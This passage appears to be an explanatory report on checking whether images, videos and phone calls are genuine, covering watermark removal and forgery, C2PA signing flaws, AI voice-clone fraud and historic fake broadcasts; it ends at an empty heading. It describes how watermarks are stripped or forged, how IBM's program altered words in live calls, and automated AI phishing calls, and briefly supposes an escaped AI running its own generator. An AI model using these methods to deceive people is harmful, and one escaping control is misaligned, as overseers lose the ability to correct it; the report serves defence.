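Engineers add watermarks deliberately, so they can make them much sturdier than the traces that generators leave by accident. In a simple scheme, the generator makes a picture of a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. It uses a secret key to divide the pixels into two random halves, then makes one half one level brighter and the other one level darker, a change too small for anyone to see.

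Software with the same key can add up the brightness of the pixels in the first half and subtract that of the pixels in the second. The result is usually within about 100,000 of zero for an unmarked picture and about a million for a marked one (author's calculation, for pixels that typically differ from the average by 50 levels). Someone without the key does not know which pixels to add and which to subtract. Practical schemes put the signal into patterns coarser than single pixels, which helps it survive compression.

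Other schemes hide the signal before the picture exists. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually refine it into a picture. The company can choose starting noise that follows a secret pattern, and later run the process backwards on the picture to estimate the starting noise.

### Removing and forging watermarks

*Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that, for several recent image watermarks, an attacker with a single marked picture could remove the watermark from a fake or add it to a real picture. The checking software identified pictures with forged watermarks, with high confidence, as output from the company whose watermark was copied.

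Protecting a watermark against removal often weakens its protection against forgery, and vice versa. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) found that the well-known scheme Stable Signature resisted forgery but not removal, while Gaussian Shading resisted removal but not forgery. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking*, however, lists Gaussian Shading among the schemes that a removal attack defeated. The two papers used different attacks, so both results can be right. Each paper also introduces a new watermark that does well in its inventors' own tests. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) notes that the field has no common benchmark for comparing schemes fairly.

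*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker can eventually erase even a strong watermark by making many small changes, as long as the attacker can tell whether the picture still looks good. The paper adds that removal often leaves traces that a detector can recognise. Those traces may not last if the attacker then compresses the picture several times.

A forged watermark could be as harmful as a missing one, but Young and colleagues describe an attack that needs no forgery. Someone uses an AI editing tool to change a trivial detail in a genuine photograph, and the saved file carries a true record that AI has edited it. A crude checking tool reports only that the picture involves AI. If the picture showed a gas cloud over the chemical plant, the plant's owners could use that report to dismiss the photograph. Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools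 show which part of a picture changed, so that people can see whether the change matters.

A careful faker can avoid watermarks, because anyone can download generators such as Wan 2.2, which made some of the fakes in Liu's benchmark, and run them without adding one. If half of all fakes carried a watermark that could still be detected, its absence would halve the odds that a clip was fake. But an adversary able to take over a television station would choose a generator that adds no watermark, and then its absence would not change the odds. Watermarks are therefore useful mainly against floods of fakes from people who rely on commercial tools and do not remove the watermarks.

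### How a signed recording works

The main standard for signed recordings comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The group calls its provenance records Content Credentials. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of the chemical plant with a camera or phone that supports the standard.

1. The device first needs a secret key and a certificate for it. On Google's Pixel 10, according to Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, a security chip creates and stores the key. Google issues the certificate only after checking that the phone is genuine and runs an approved camera app. The phone uses each key for a single photograph, so that nobody can link a person's pictures to each other.
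2. When the photographer presses the shutter, the device writes a list of statements about the picture, including details of the camera and a small copy of the image. It adds a *hash*, a short number computed from the picture's data that changes if the data changes. It signs the list with the secret key and stores everything inside the picture file.
3. A time-stamping service can then sign the hash together with the current time, which shows that the picture existed by then. The Pixel 10 can do this without a connection, using a secure clock that its owner cannot reset.
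4. If an editor at the newspaper crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed record of the change and keeps the original one.
5. The viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and confirms that the certificate comes from an issuer on a list of trusted ones.

*Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, describes these records as evidence for viewers to weigh and does not require software to decide whether a picture is true. C2PA reports that version 2.3 of the standard extends signing to live video. Haller describes a demonstration in which the broadcaster signs each few-second segment of a stream separately and the viewer's player checks each segment as it arrives. If someone alters, replaces or reorders a segment, the player shows a failure. The evening news could work this way, at least for people who watch online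 with a player that checks the signatures.

### Staged scenes and filmed screens

A valid signature shows that a particular device or organisation signed the file and that the protected parts have not changed since, but not that the scene was what it seemed to be. Eugène Appert posed actors for his photographs of executions after the Paris Commune. If he had used a signing camera, those photographs would have carried valid signatures. The edit history would have revealed only that he later swapped the heads, and only if his software had recorded the change.

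A camera that signs its recordings will also sign footage of a good screen. Some of Sony's cameras for news organisations record depth, which can reveal that the subject was flat. Without depth data or a similar safeguard, the signature correctly confirms that the camera captured that light at that moment, but not that the scene was real. Young and colleagues write that trust in a recording's content depends on how far the viewer trusts whoever signed it. Intruders who seize a television station can use its signing system too, so their forged bulletin will pass every signature check.

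### When Nikon's cameras signed AI images

In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera would sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the camera's mode for combining several exposures into one image accepted unsigned pictures. A later demonstration produced an exact copy of an AI-generated image with a valid Nikon signature. Neither demonstration required breaking the cryptography or extracting the key.

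Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But a camera kept its certificate until it next connected to Nikon's online service, so anyone who kept a camera offline could continue signing pictures, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports. Online checking tools still accepted these new pictures because they did not normally check whether a certificate had been revoked.

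Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) published the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They found that one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature on an AI image as valid more than six months after the signing certificate was revoked, while another approved tool rejected it. They blame the specification, which makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

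They also found that someone could replace the trusted time stamp on a signed picture without the checking tools detecting the change. They changed the recorded location on a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro as well. Google had left the location outside the protected part of the file so that owners could remove it for privacy. An adversary could use either weakness to pass off a genuine picture of last year's leak in another city as one from tonight. A signed image can also fail the check as it ages. One from an Arizona state pilot passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

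Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that journalists and courts should not yet rely on the standard. Young and colleagues, who work for a company that helped found C2PA, are more optimistic but agree on much of this. They regard a signature as highly reliable when a well-run data centre makes and signs the recording, and much less reliable when it comes from an ordinary camera without secure hardware. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of the suggestions from Golaszewski and colleagues and also lets a certificate show how secure the signing device is. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining problems they had raised.

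### What platforms do with the records

A signed record helps only if it reaches the viewer. Platforms recompress what people upload, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that any recompression changes the data, which breaks the match with the hash even when the picture looks the same. To keep the record useful, a platform has to check it on arrival and then sign a new one. Many platforms discard it instead. People can also lose the record by accident. In The Decoder's test, the download button on Sora's site preserved it, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" saved the same video without it.

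The news site Indicator has twice audited whether platforms label AI content. In the first audit, in 2025, it published 516 posts on five major platforms and found that the platforms repeatedly failed to label them. In the second, from March 2026, a reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. All the platforms except Instagram had improved.

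Some of the failures began with the generators. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its own generator did not appear to attach Content Credentials. The system could work well when a generator attached what platforms expected. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry's standards body, IPTC, found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

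These audits measured how often platforms labelled fakes, not how often a genuine signed bulletin keeps its record, which would matter more to the couple. Labelling only some fakes may also do harm. Lynch and Hanna cite research showing that people who see labels on some AI content wrongly assume that unlabelled content is real. Google therefore prefers to divide recordings into those with proof of how they were made and those without. This avoids the false reassurance, but for now it puts most genuine recordings in the group without proof.

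If a file has lost its signed record, a watermark can carry a reference number that leads to a stored copy. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from records, watermarks and *fingerprints*, which are approximate hashes that stay the same after small changes. Only 20 gave a highly reliable answer, and all 20 involved a signed record whose hash matched the file exactly, whether the record was still attached or was found through a watermark. A recompressed clip would usually not match exactly. Young and colleagues would leave such uncertain matches to forensic experts and not show them to the public.

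### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it, as far as technically feasible. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Young and colleagues, the law as it stood in January 2026 set this duty to begin in August 2026. By that January, the European Commission had proposed extra time for generators already on the market.

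California's AI Transparency Act takes effect in stages. From August 2026 the companies it covers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and the date. They must also offer users a visible label and provide a public tool for detecting their own output. From January 2027 large platforms must look for provenance records, keep them where technically feasible and show users what they contain. Sites that host generators may no longer knowingly offer any that don't add the hidden mark. From 2028 makers of new cameras and phones sold in California must give owners the option of adding provenance data.

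The 2027 duty on platforms could fix much of what Indicator found. The Californian act also requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues say present technology cannot achieve this against skilled attackers. The public detection tools may help those attackers, who can keep altering a fake until the tool no longer finds the mark. The rules also work only on companies that intend to comply. A hostile government or an escaped AI could run a generator it had downloaded years earlier.

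### Checking a recording when the adversary controls the lines

All these tools can help a little against flooding, but network control changes what each of them can do.

The couple could run a detector at home if they had installed it beforehand. But the adversary could test its fakes on the same detector and send only those that passed. Because the adversary also carries every genuine video, it could recompress the genuine videos until the detector could no longer tell them from the fakes. Watermark checks often need a connection, because companies keep the keys secret to make removal and forgery harder. The adversary could block the company's answer even if it could not forge one. Young and colleagues suggest that attackers might also overload a checking service just before a fast-moving disinformation campaign.

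A signature check can run offline. The file contains the record, and C2PA made offline checking a design goal. Encypher offers software that makes no network requests during a check and uses lists of trusted signers that the user supplies. If the couple already had the software and the right list on their phone, they could check a signed bulletin however it reached them, even on a memory card from a neighbour.

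The adversary can still easily remove the records. C2PA acknowledges that its design offers no protection against complete removal. If every video reaches the couple unsigned, they cannot tell a genuine one that has lost its record from a fake that never had one. A missing signature would be a warning only if they knew that this broadcaster always signs its bulletins, much as browsers require a certificate from every secure site.

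Revocation is harder to handle offline. Suppose the adversary steals a broadcaster's signing key at noon and the broadcaster revokes the certificate at one o'clock. At seven the adversary sends the couple a forged bulletin with a valid signature and blocks the message telling their phone about the revocation. If the software accepts the bulletin, as the tools did with Nikon's cameras, the couple are deceived. If it instead rejects everything whose status it cannot confirm, the adversary can make it reject every genuine bulletin by blocking the lookup.

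C2PA partly addresses this by having the signer fetch, at the time of signing, a signed statement that the certificate is still good, and include it in the file. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* adds that a trusted time stamp can show that someone made the signature while the certificate was valid, so the viewer's software need not go online. These measures protect genuine bulletins from before the theft. A thief also can't obtain a fresh statement after one o'clock, so software that requires one can reject later forgeries. The measures do nothing about forgeries from the hour before the broadcaster noticed, and Golaszewski and colleagues found that they could replace the time stamps, which makes the protection less reassuring.

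Certificates that expire after a day would limit the damage further, because the stolen key would soon stop working even on a phone that had received no notice of the theft. The broadcaster would then have to renew its certificate daily, over lines that the adversary might also control. The couple's phone would also need the correct time, which many phones get over the network.

### Checking a recording on a phone the adversary controls

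An adversary who controls the phone can fake the result of a signature check as easily as they can fake a safety number. Young and colleagues consider computers especially exposed, because anyone with administrator rights can alter any ordinary program. Current phones are better protected and can prove to an outside service that they are running unmodified software, but the owner would need a trustworthy way to see the result of that check.

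An attacker who controls a device can also use it to sign fake recordings. A security chip can prevent the attacker from copying the secret key, but Young and colleagues warn that it offers much less protection against a rogue program on the same device that uses the chip to sign something. An adversary who controlled all the phones on a street might produce signed pictures of the same invented gas cloud from a dozen neighbours' phones, each with a valid record. The couple could expose the fakes only by asking the neighbours in person what they had photographed.

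## Calls in a relative's voice: demonstrations, trials and fraud reports

An adversary can fake a call from the couple's daughter in two ways. It can ring them and pretend to be her, as fraudsters already do, or it can intercept a real call and change part of what she says. To pretend to be her, it needs only a copy of her voice and a plausible story, and the couple can expose it by ringing her number, as long as the adversary doesn't control that line. To alter a real call, it must control the line, the calling service or one of the phones, or trick both sides into joining a call it has set up. The couple would find this much harder to notice, because nearly everything they heard would come from their real daughter.

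### New calls from an impostor

Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) describes a recent case in which a man told Deborah Del Mastro, a California woman, that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, Sarah. He played a short recording of Sarah's panicked voice, and Del Mastro wired him $5,400. When Sarah did not appear at the agreed pick-up spot, her mother called her and found that she was at work. The man did the talking himself, so the scam did not require a voice that could answer questions.

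*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) recreated this kind of fraud with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a call in that voice from a number they trusted. The familiar voice and number were highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. Participants in both roles thought the trick would work especially well in a family emergency, such as a kidnapping, an arrest or a car accident. The only immediate defence they could suggest was a family code word that a scammer could not easily guess.

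This experiment is closer to the couple's situation than the listening tests, in which volunteers mostly judged clips of strangers and celebrities. But seven receivers are too few to show how often such a call would succeed, or how much the trusted phone number contributed. An older field test, in which researchers made simulated scam calls, suggests that the number matters. ASU Now's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reports that people who entered Social Security digits and answered a follow-up survey had found the company's caller ID convincing. Some of those calls were about tax, so the result may not carry over to a relative's number.

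Zhang, Xian and Schuab, in *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, interviewed seven people who had experienced deepfake fraud. Most had thought of deepfakes as entertainment. During the fraud they relied on familiar voices and the social situation instead of checking who was calling, and they more readily believed impersonations of people they knew moderately well. A clone of a cousin's voice might therefore be more effective than a clone of a daughter's, although seven interviews are weak evidence for this.

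A much larger experiment from July 2026, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, involved 4,100 American adults. Each heard a recording or read a transcript of one call and answered questions about it. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure whether they would. The figure was 36.1% for the most effective version, which used a cloned voice of a sister in distress. Participants were not under pressure to act, and the voice was not their own sister's, so the rate for a live call could be higher or lower.

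How persuasive people found the caller predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured, whether or not they thought the caller was an AI. A parent may therefore suspect that a voice is artificial and still pay in case it is real. Participants identified 70.3% of the AI voices, but they recognised human voices at most 46% of the time, so much of their apparent skill was a tendency to suspect any voice.

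One impostor can also imitate several people at once. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, describe how an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million in 2024 during a video call with deepfakes of several company executives. The executives' apparent agreement may have reassured the employee, although the same criminals controlled all the deepfakes.

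### Calls without a human caller

Fraudsters once needed a person on the phone for every victim. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested whether software could hold the whole conversation. They built a system called ViKing and recruited 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls without knowing that the callers were automated, and in one of them ViKing tried to obtain a secret, such as the secretary's password or the chief executive's direct number.

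ViKing got the secret from 124 of the 240 people, or 52%. Among the 60 who had been told only to act professionally, 46 gave it away. The strongest warning, that fraudsters had already targeted the company by phone, helped a good deal, but 20 of the 60 people who received it still gave the secret away. The secrets were invented, so people had less reason to protect them than in real life, and being helpful was part of their role. ViKing posed as business contacts, not relatives.

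Of the 116 people who did not reveal the secret, 48 put the caller off by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email, so they did not have to decide whether the voice was real. The couple could likewise tell any caller that they will ring back, which works as long as the ordinary phone network connects them to the number they dial.

Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how much warning people had received. That is about 39 cents per attempt, so a million such calls would have cost roughly $390,000 at 2024 prices (author's calculation), which a government could easily afford.

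Criminals also need to make a profit. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* estimates that a scam using human callers on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while one using the better AI voices would make $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, a fraudster would need 226 to 655 days of continuous calling to recover the cost of building the system. The comparison probably exaggerates AI's advantage, because many gangs do not pay American wages. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work on investment scams.

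### Changing a few words of a real call

In February 2024 IBM demonstrated a man-in-the-middle attack that inserted a false bank account number into a conversation between two real people. Lee, in *Audio-jacking*, describes a program that intercepts what each speaker says. Speech recognition turns each sentence into text, and a language model checks whether it contains a chosen kind of information, in this case an account number. The program plays the original recording to the other person unless the sentence contains an account number. In that case, the model replaces the number, and a voice clone prepared in advance speaks the altered sentence.

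Lee, who was IBM Security's chief architect of threat intelligence, writes that the same method could change what is said about someone's blood type or the instructions given to a pilot. In the couple's case, it could change "the north road is closed" to "the north road is open". If they asked their daughter about her childhood or for a family code word, she would answer correctly. Her answers would confirm that she was on the line, but they would not reveal that the adversary had changed only what she said about the road.

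The program in the demonstration had to send data to remote services, which caused pauses, so Lee had it fill them by, for example, asking for a second to look something up. The clone also had to match the speaker's tone and speed. Lee expected longer and more complicated conversations to be harder to manipulate without either person noticing.

The components have improved since then. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed only three months later. It could keep up with a live conversation, although OpenAI had not designed it to alter other people's calls. Language models have also become much better at following long conversations.

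Faster computers cannot remove all of the delay, however. IBM's program waited for a whole sentence before deciding what to do with it, so if the daughter took six seconds to describe the roadblock, her parents would start hearing the description at least six seconds after she began. A program could pass words on sooner, but it could not take them back if the end of the sentence showed that they needed changing. Replacing an account number is easier, because phrases like "my account number is" signal what is coming.

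*CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports that people usually notice delays of more than about a fifth of a second because they start to hear echoes and talk over each other. But the couple might blame a long delay on an overloaded network, especially during an evacuation. The adversary could also avoid the problem by altering recorded voice messages instead of live calls, since nobody expects a message to arrive instantly.

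Lee advises people to repeat important information in different words. Axios' *IBM researchers use AI voices to hijack phone calls* explains that chatbots still struggled with basic conversational cues, so paraphrasing could confuse them. This advice is weaker now. The adversary controls what both people hear, so when the mother asks, "So we can get out to the north?", the daughter could hear, "So we can't get out to the north?" The adversary could then pass on her answer, "That's right", unchanged. Paraphrasing still gives the adversary more to keep consistent, and a mistake could expose the deception, but a check that seems to succeed does not prove much.

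An end-to-end encrypted call would protect the couple from someone who controls only the line, provided that their phones have the right keys. It would not help against the first method Lee suggests, installing malicious software on a victim's phone, because the software can alter the sound before encryption or after decryption. An attacker could also break into an internet calling service. Or the attacker could ring both victims and connect them, which takes some skill at deception but no control of the network. The mother and daughter could defeat that last method by hanging up and dialling each other's usual numbers.

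### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's figures for 2025 were its first to detail losses from AI-related fraud, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The other main American source is the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. It counts imposter scams of every kind, including those that arrive by text, email and social media (FTC, 2026).

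| Type of report, 2025 | Number of reports | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime (FBI) | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| Any crime where the complaint mentions AI (FBI) | 22,364 | $893 million |
| "Distress" scams imitating a loved one (FBI) | not given | over $5 million |
| Government impersonation (FBI) | 32,424 | $798 million |
| Government impersonation where the complaint mentions AI (FBI) | 260 | $7 million |
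| All imposter scams (FTC) | about 1 million | $3.5 billion |

Calls that imitate a relative account for very little of this money. Losses from the distress scams were equal to less than 1% of the losses from all AI-linked crimes, and fake investments caused most of the latter. Money is also an incomplete measure of harm. Quartz (2026) reports that about four in five people who told the FTC about an imposter scam lost nothing, and that the median loss among the others was $700. If a family believed for an hour that their daughter had been kidnapped but did not pay, the total would not include the harm to them.

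The totals are also too low because many victims never report a fraud. An FTC official told The Spokesman-Review that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones (*Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online crime in 2025, about seven times what they reported to the FBI (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026).

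The federation also estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, again about seven times the FBI's figure (author's calculation). The estimate therefore seems to be the FBI's figure scaled up, not separate evidence of how often criminals use AI. Multiplying the losses from distress scams by seven would give about $35 million, still a small part of all imposter fraud. This is only a rough guide because reporting rates may differ between crimes.

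The FBI's categories make scam calls in a relative's voice harder to count. The FBI assigns each complaint to one type of crime and puts distress scams under confidence and romance fraud. But a fake kidnapping also fits its definition of extortion, which includes threats of physical harm. Complaints about almost identical calls could therefore be counted under different crimes.

None of these numbers measures how often fraudsters clone voices. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it refers to AI. The label might therefore include someone who lost money to a fake company offering AI-run investments, even if the criminals never used AI, and it probably misses someone who paid after hearing a clone of their grandson's voice and never suspected it was fake. Total investment losses are much larger than those linked to AI, and the FBI argues from this that many victims do not realise AI was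 involved. That may be true, but the gap could also exist because most of those frauds did not involve AI.

Victims of phone fraud can usually only describe the voice from memory. Fraudsters were imitating distressed grandchildren long before voice cloning, using actors who cried or mumbled, so a grandmother's certainty that she heard her grandson does not show that software produced the voice. Investigators would need a recording of the call or the criminals' equipment to establish that.

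### Signing the caller's number

The number on the screen persuades people, but *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025) describes spoofing, or faking that number, as trivial. American regulators have required phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a countermeasure in which the company where a call starts attaches a digital signature containing one of three grades. Grade A means the company knows its customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. Grade B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and grade C means only that it knows where the call entered its network.

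Rabhi and colleagues list several gaps in the call-signing system. It works only on networks that carry calls as internet data, and a call that passes through older equipment often loses its signature. Companies sign calls with certificates from an American system that does not extend worldwide. People usually cannot see a call's grade. Automated nuisance calls make up 25% of calls graded B and 33% of those graded C.

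The couple's phone could reject every call without an A, but it would then reject many genuine calls too, just as rejecting every video without a signed record would exclude genuine videos that have lost theirs.

Even an A would not identify the person speaking. A thief with the daughter's phone would get an A, and so could someone who had persuaded her phone company to move her number to another device, which is known as a SIM swap. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025. Caller-ID signing makes ordinary fraud harder, but it offers almost no protection against an adversary who controls the phone company, because they could sign any call.

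### Proving a shared secret inside the call

Rabhi and colleagues designed CallShield, a system that identifies callers without relying on their phone numbers. Two people first give their phones a shared secret key, for example when they meet. During a later call, the phones exchange hidden messages by slightly changing the sound of the voices. This is a form of audio watermarking, used here to identify a caller rather than to mark AI-generated content.

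If the daughter rings her mother, the check works as follows:

1. The daughter's phone hides a short signal in her speech to announce that it wants to prove its identity.
2. The mother's phone replies with a random number of 128 bits, hidden in the sound going the other way.
3. The daughter's phone combines this number with the secret key to compute a 128-bit code and sends it back.
4. The mother's phone does the same calculation. If the codes match, it confirms that the caller has the key.

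A voice clone does not help an impostor pass this check, because the code depends on the key and not on anyone's voice. A recording of an earlier call does not help either, because each call uses a new random number. This is an improvement on reading a code aloud.

The check takes 63 seconds on average because the sound of a phone call can carry very little hidden data. CallShield hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech, or 25 bits a second. It expands each 128-bit message to 511 bits so that the receiving phone can correct errors. The random number and the reply therefore take about 20 seconds each (author's calculation), and shorter signals, pauses and repeated attempts take up the rest.

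With up to three attempts at each step, the check succeeded 99.2% of the time on clear audio and at least 95% of the time with common interference. It never accepted a caller without the key. If a family received 990 real calls and ten fakes, as in the earlier example, CallShield would stop all ten fakes and fail to confirm between about 8 and 50 of the real calls (author's calculation). People judging by ear would reject about 319 of the real calls. However, the researchers added the hidden messages to recorded conversations and simulated the phone line, so real networks may cause more failures.

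A minute is also long enough for a fraudster to describe a kidnapping and demand silence. A daughter in real trouble may have to borrow a stranger's phone, which would not have the key. Fraudsters often claim to be using a borrowed phone too, so a family would still need another way to check calls from unfamiliar phones.

CallShield's design assumes that the attacker cannot compromise a phone company or take over a call in progress. An attacker who can do either could let the hidden messages through, wait for the mother's phone to confirm the caller, and then start changing words as IBM's program did. The code proves that the daughter's phone took part in the exchange, but it does not verify what she says afterwards. End-to-end encryption protects every word of a call against an attacker on the line, so CallShield is mainly useful for ordinary phone calls, which lack it.

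### Asking the caller to do something difficult

People without special software can ask a caller to do something that a voice clone does badly, instead of waiting for it to make a mistake. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University proposed such tests in 2023, such as humming a tune or clapping, because the software of the time was trained mainly on ordinary speech and often distorted other sounds.

Other weaknesses suggest further tests. The FBI has received reports of fake job applicants on video calls whose coughs and sneezes did not match the picture. ViKing often interrupted people who were spelling out a password one character at a time, because it treated pauses as the end of an answer. *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer* (2026) found that widely used cloning tools make people sound warmer, more authoritative and more like customer service staff than they do in life. A parent might therefore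 be able to detect a cloned voice by asking the caller to whisper, or to do their daughter's usual impression of an uncle.

Most of these weaknesses are unlikely to last. Developers want their products to laugh, sing and wait through a pause, so ordinary commercial improvements will remove them, with or without demand from criminals. An attacker can also practise a published test in private until the software passes. Kamel and colleagues conclude that existing defences against fake voices are largely reactive and that attackers who adapt can get around them. A test might work for a few months or a couple of years, but a family would have no reliable way of knowing when it had stopped working.

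An outdated test can be dangerous because people continue to trust it. Suppose the couple think there is an even chance that a caller is fake. If the test catches nine in ten clones and wrongly fails one in ten real callers, a pass reduces the chance of a fake to 10%. If cloning software improves and the test catches only three in ten clones, a pass reduces the chance only to about 44% (author's calculation). The couple would hear the same humming in both cases and might be equally reassured.

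A human impostor who uses voice conversion can understand any request, however strange, and the software only has to convert the response. Either kind of impostor can refuse, perhaps by claiming to be hurt or surrounded by police. A real daughter might refuse for the same reasons, so the couple could not treat a refusal as proof of a fake.

Questions about private knowledge should stay useful for longer, because a better voice generator does not help an impostor learn what the family ate at lunch. They become weaker as the adversary learns more about the family, and someone who has read their messages for a year may know a great deal. A fact that nobody has typed, photographed or mentioned near a phone is safer. Even a question about such a fact can expose only an impostor. It would not reveal that a call from the real daughter had been altered, because she would know the answer.

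## Fake broadcasts that really aired and how people found out

Viewers cannot question a newsreader the way a family can question a suspicious caller, so when real stations have aired false reports, people have had to check them in other ways. Unlike laboratory tests, these broadcasts show how people reacted when they did not know that anything might be fake and some thought their lives were at stake. However, the records are less complete than a laboratory's, and the most famous case has been badly exaggerated over time.

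### The War of the Worlds

On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast a radio play in which news flashes interrupt dance music to report that Martians have landed in New Jersey. Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton University, later estimated that six million people heard it, 1.7 million believed it was news and 1.2 million were frightened. Time's *Radio* reported these figures when his book came out in 1940, and textbooks still tell the story of a national panic.

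The true figures are probably much lower. Slate (2013) reports that a ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and only 2% said they were listening to a play or to Orson Welles, its director. None said they were listening to the news. Cantril relied on a survey taken six weeks later, after newspapers had made the play famous, and its estimate of the audience was more than twice as large as any other. He also treated people who were excited or disturbed as if they had panicked, although a thriller might excite or disturb people without making them panic.

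Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, estimate that fewer than 50 Americans fled outdoors during the 1938 *War of the Worlds* radio broadcast. That is hard to reconcile with *War of the Worlds newspaper accounts*, a reproduction of press reports from 1938, which describes more than twenty families on a single block in Newark running outside with wet towels over their faces because they feared gas. Newspapers had a reason to exaggerate, since radio was taking their advertisers. W. Joseph Campbell, who studies media myths, says in the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* (2011) that wire services inferred widespread fear from a few scattered anecdotes, and that newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries. The low estimate is easier to believe, although historians can count only people who left some record.

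Cantril's interviews cannot show how many people believed the broadcast, but they are still useful for showing how people checked it. Herta Herzog, who conducted the first interviews, called this "checking up", according to archival research in Pooley and Socolow's *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (2013). Listeners read the radio listings in the newspaper, looked out of the window, went next door or telephoned the fire service, according to the University of Sydney's *The Invasion from Mars* (2018). Others tried another station and heard nobody panicking, or noticed that the army had arrived impossibly fast. PsyBlog's *Invasion From Mars* reports that the people who did not check at all were also the most fearful. Fear may have stopped them from checking, or they may have stayed afraid because they did not check.

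Some checks made matters worse. Listeners who rang a friend sometimes found the friend in a panic too. Police in Maplewood, New Jersey, told callers, "We know as much as you do. Keep your radio tuned in," and added that there was no immediate danger in Maplewood. The callers had reached real police officers, who knew their own town but had no information about the invasion beyond what was on the radio. If the couple rang their local police about the gas leak, they might get much the same answer, and learn something about the streets near the police station but nothing about the chemical plant.

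### Belgium's false secession

On 13 December 2006 RTBF, the public broadcaster for French-speaking Belgium, interrupted its evening programme with what looked like a special bulletin. Its regular newsreader, in the regular studio, announced that Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north, was declaring independence. Well-known political reporters appeared live from seven places, and one reported that the king had left the country. Jäckel and Pauly (2009), in *Die Spaltung Belgiens als Fernsehfiktion*, explain that an RTBF journalist had worked on the programme for two years, hoping to make people talk about the country's divisions. A caption reading "This is perhaps not a fiction" appeared for three seconds before the bulletin began, which gave viewers little warning.

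The audience grew from 351,000 to 670,000 in about forty minutes, presumably because viewers told other people to switch on. At about a quarter to nine, landline calls were 46% above normal for a Wednesday, and mobile calls rose by 50% soon afterwards. Between eight and nine o'clock, visits to RTBF's website tripled and visits to the newspaper *Le Soir*'s website quadrupled. Some people rang newspapers to ask whether the report was true. RTBF had set up a call centre, which received 31,368 calls and 21,338 text messages.

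The only figures on belief come from RTBF's own text-message poll, in which 89% of respondents said they had believed the report for at least some time, 5% said they had seen through it immediately, and another 5% said they had believed it to the end. Jäckel and Pauly treat these numbers with caution because only people who stayed for the studio discussion afterwards took part. Viewers who recognised the hoax at once may well have switched off, so the true share of believers was probably lower. Some foreign diplomats also believed the report, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Embassies and public duped by Belgian TV hoax* (2006).

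The programme contained many mistakes. It showed thousands of people celebrating in Antwerp three minutes after the vote, too soon for such a crowd to gather. In one report, the police wore both summer and winter uniforms because RTBF had cut together old footage. Few viewers seem to have noticed these mistakes in the first minutes. Someone faking the same evening with AI could show all the police in the right uniforms for December, but would still have to make the timing of events plausible.

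RTBF itself revealed that the broadcast was fake, after the minister responsible for broadcasting demanded it. The ambiguous caption returned 28 minutes into the programme, and from the 33rd minute the words "This is a fiction" stayed on screen. The newsreader also said so at least ten times. If the 5% who reported believing the broadcast to the end answered seriously, they believed it even though that message had been on screen for an hour.

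### Georgia's false invasion

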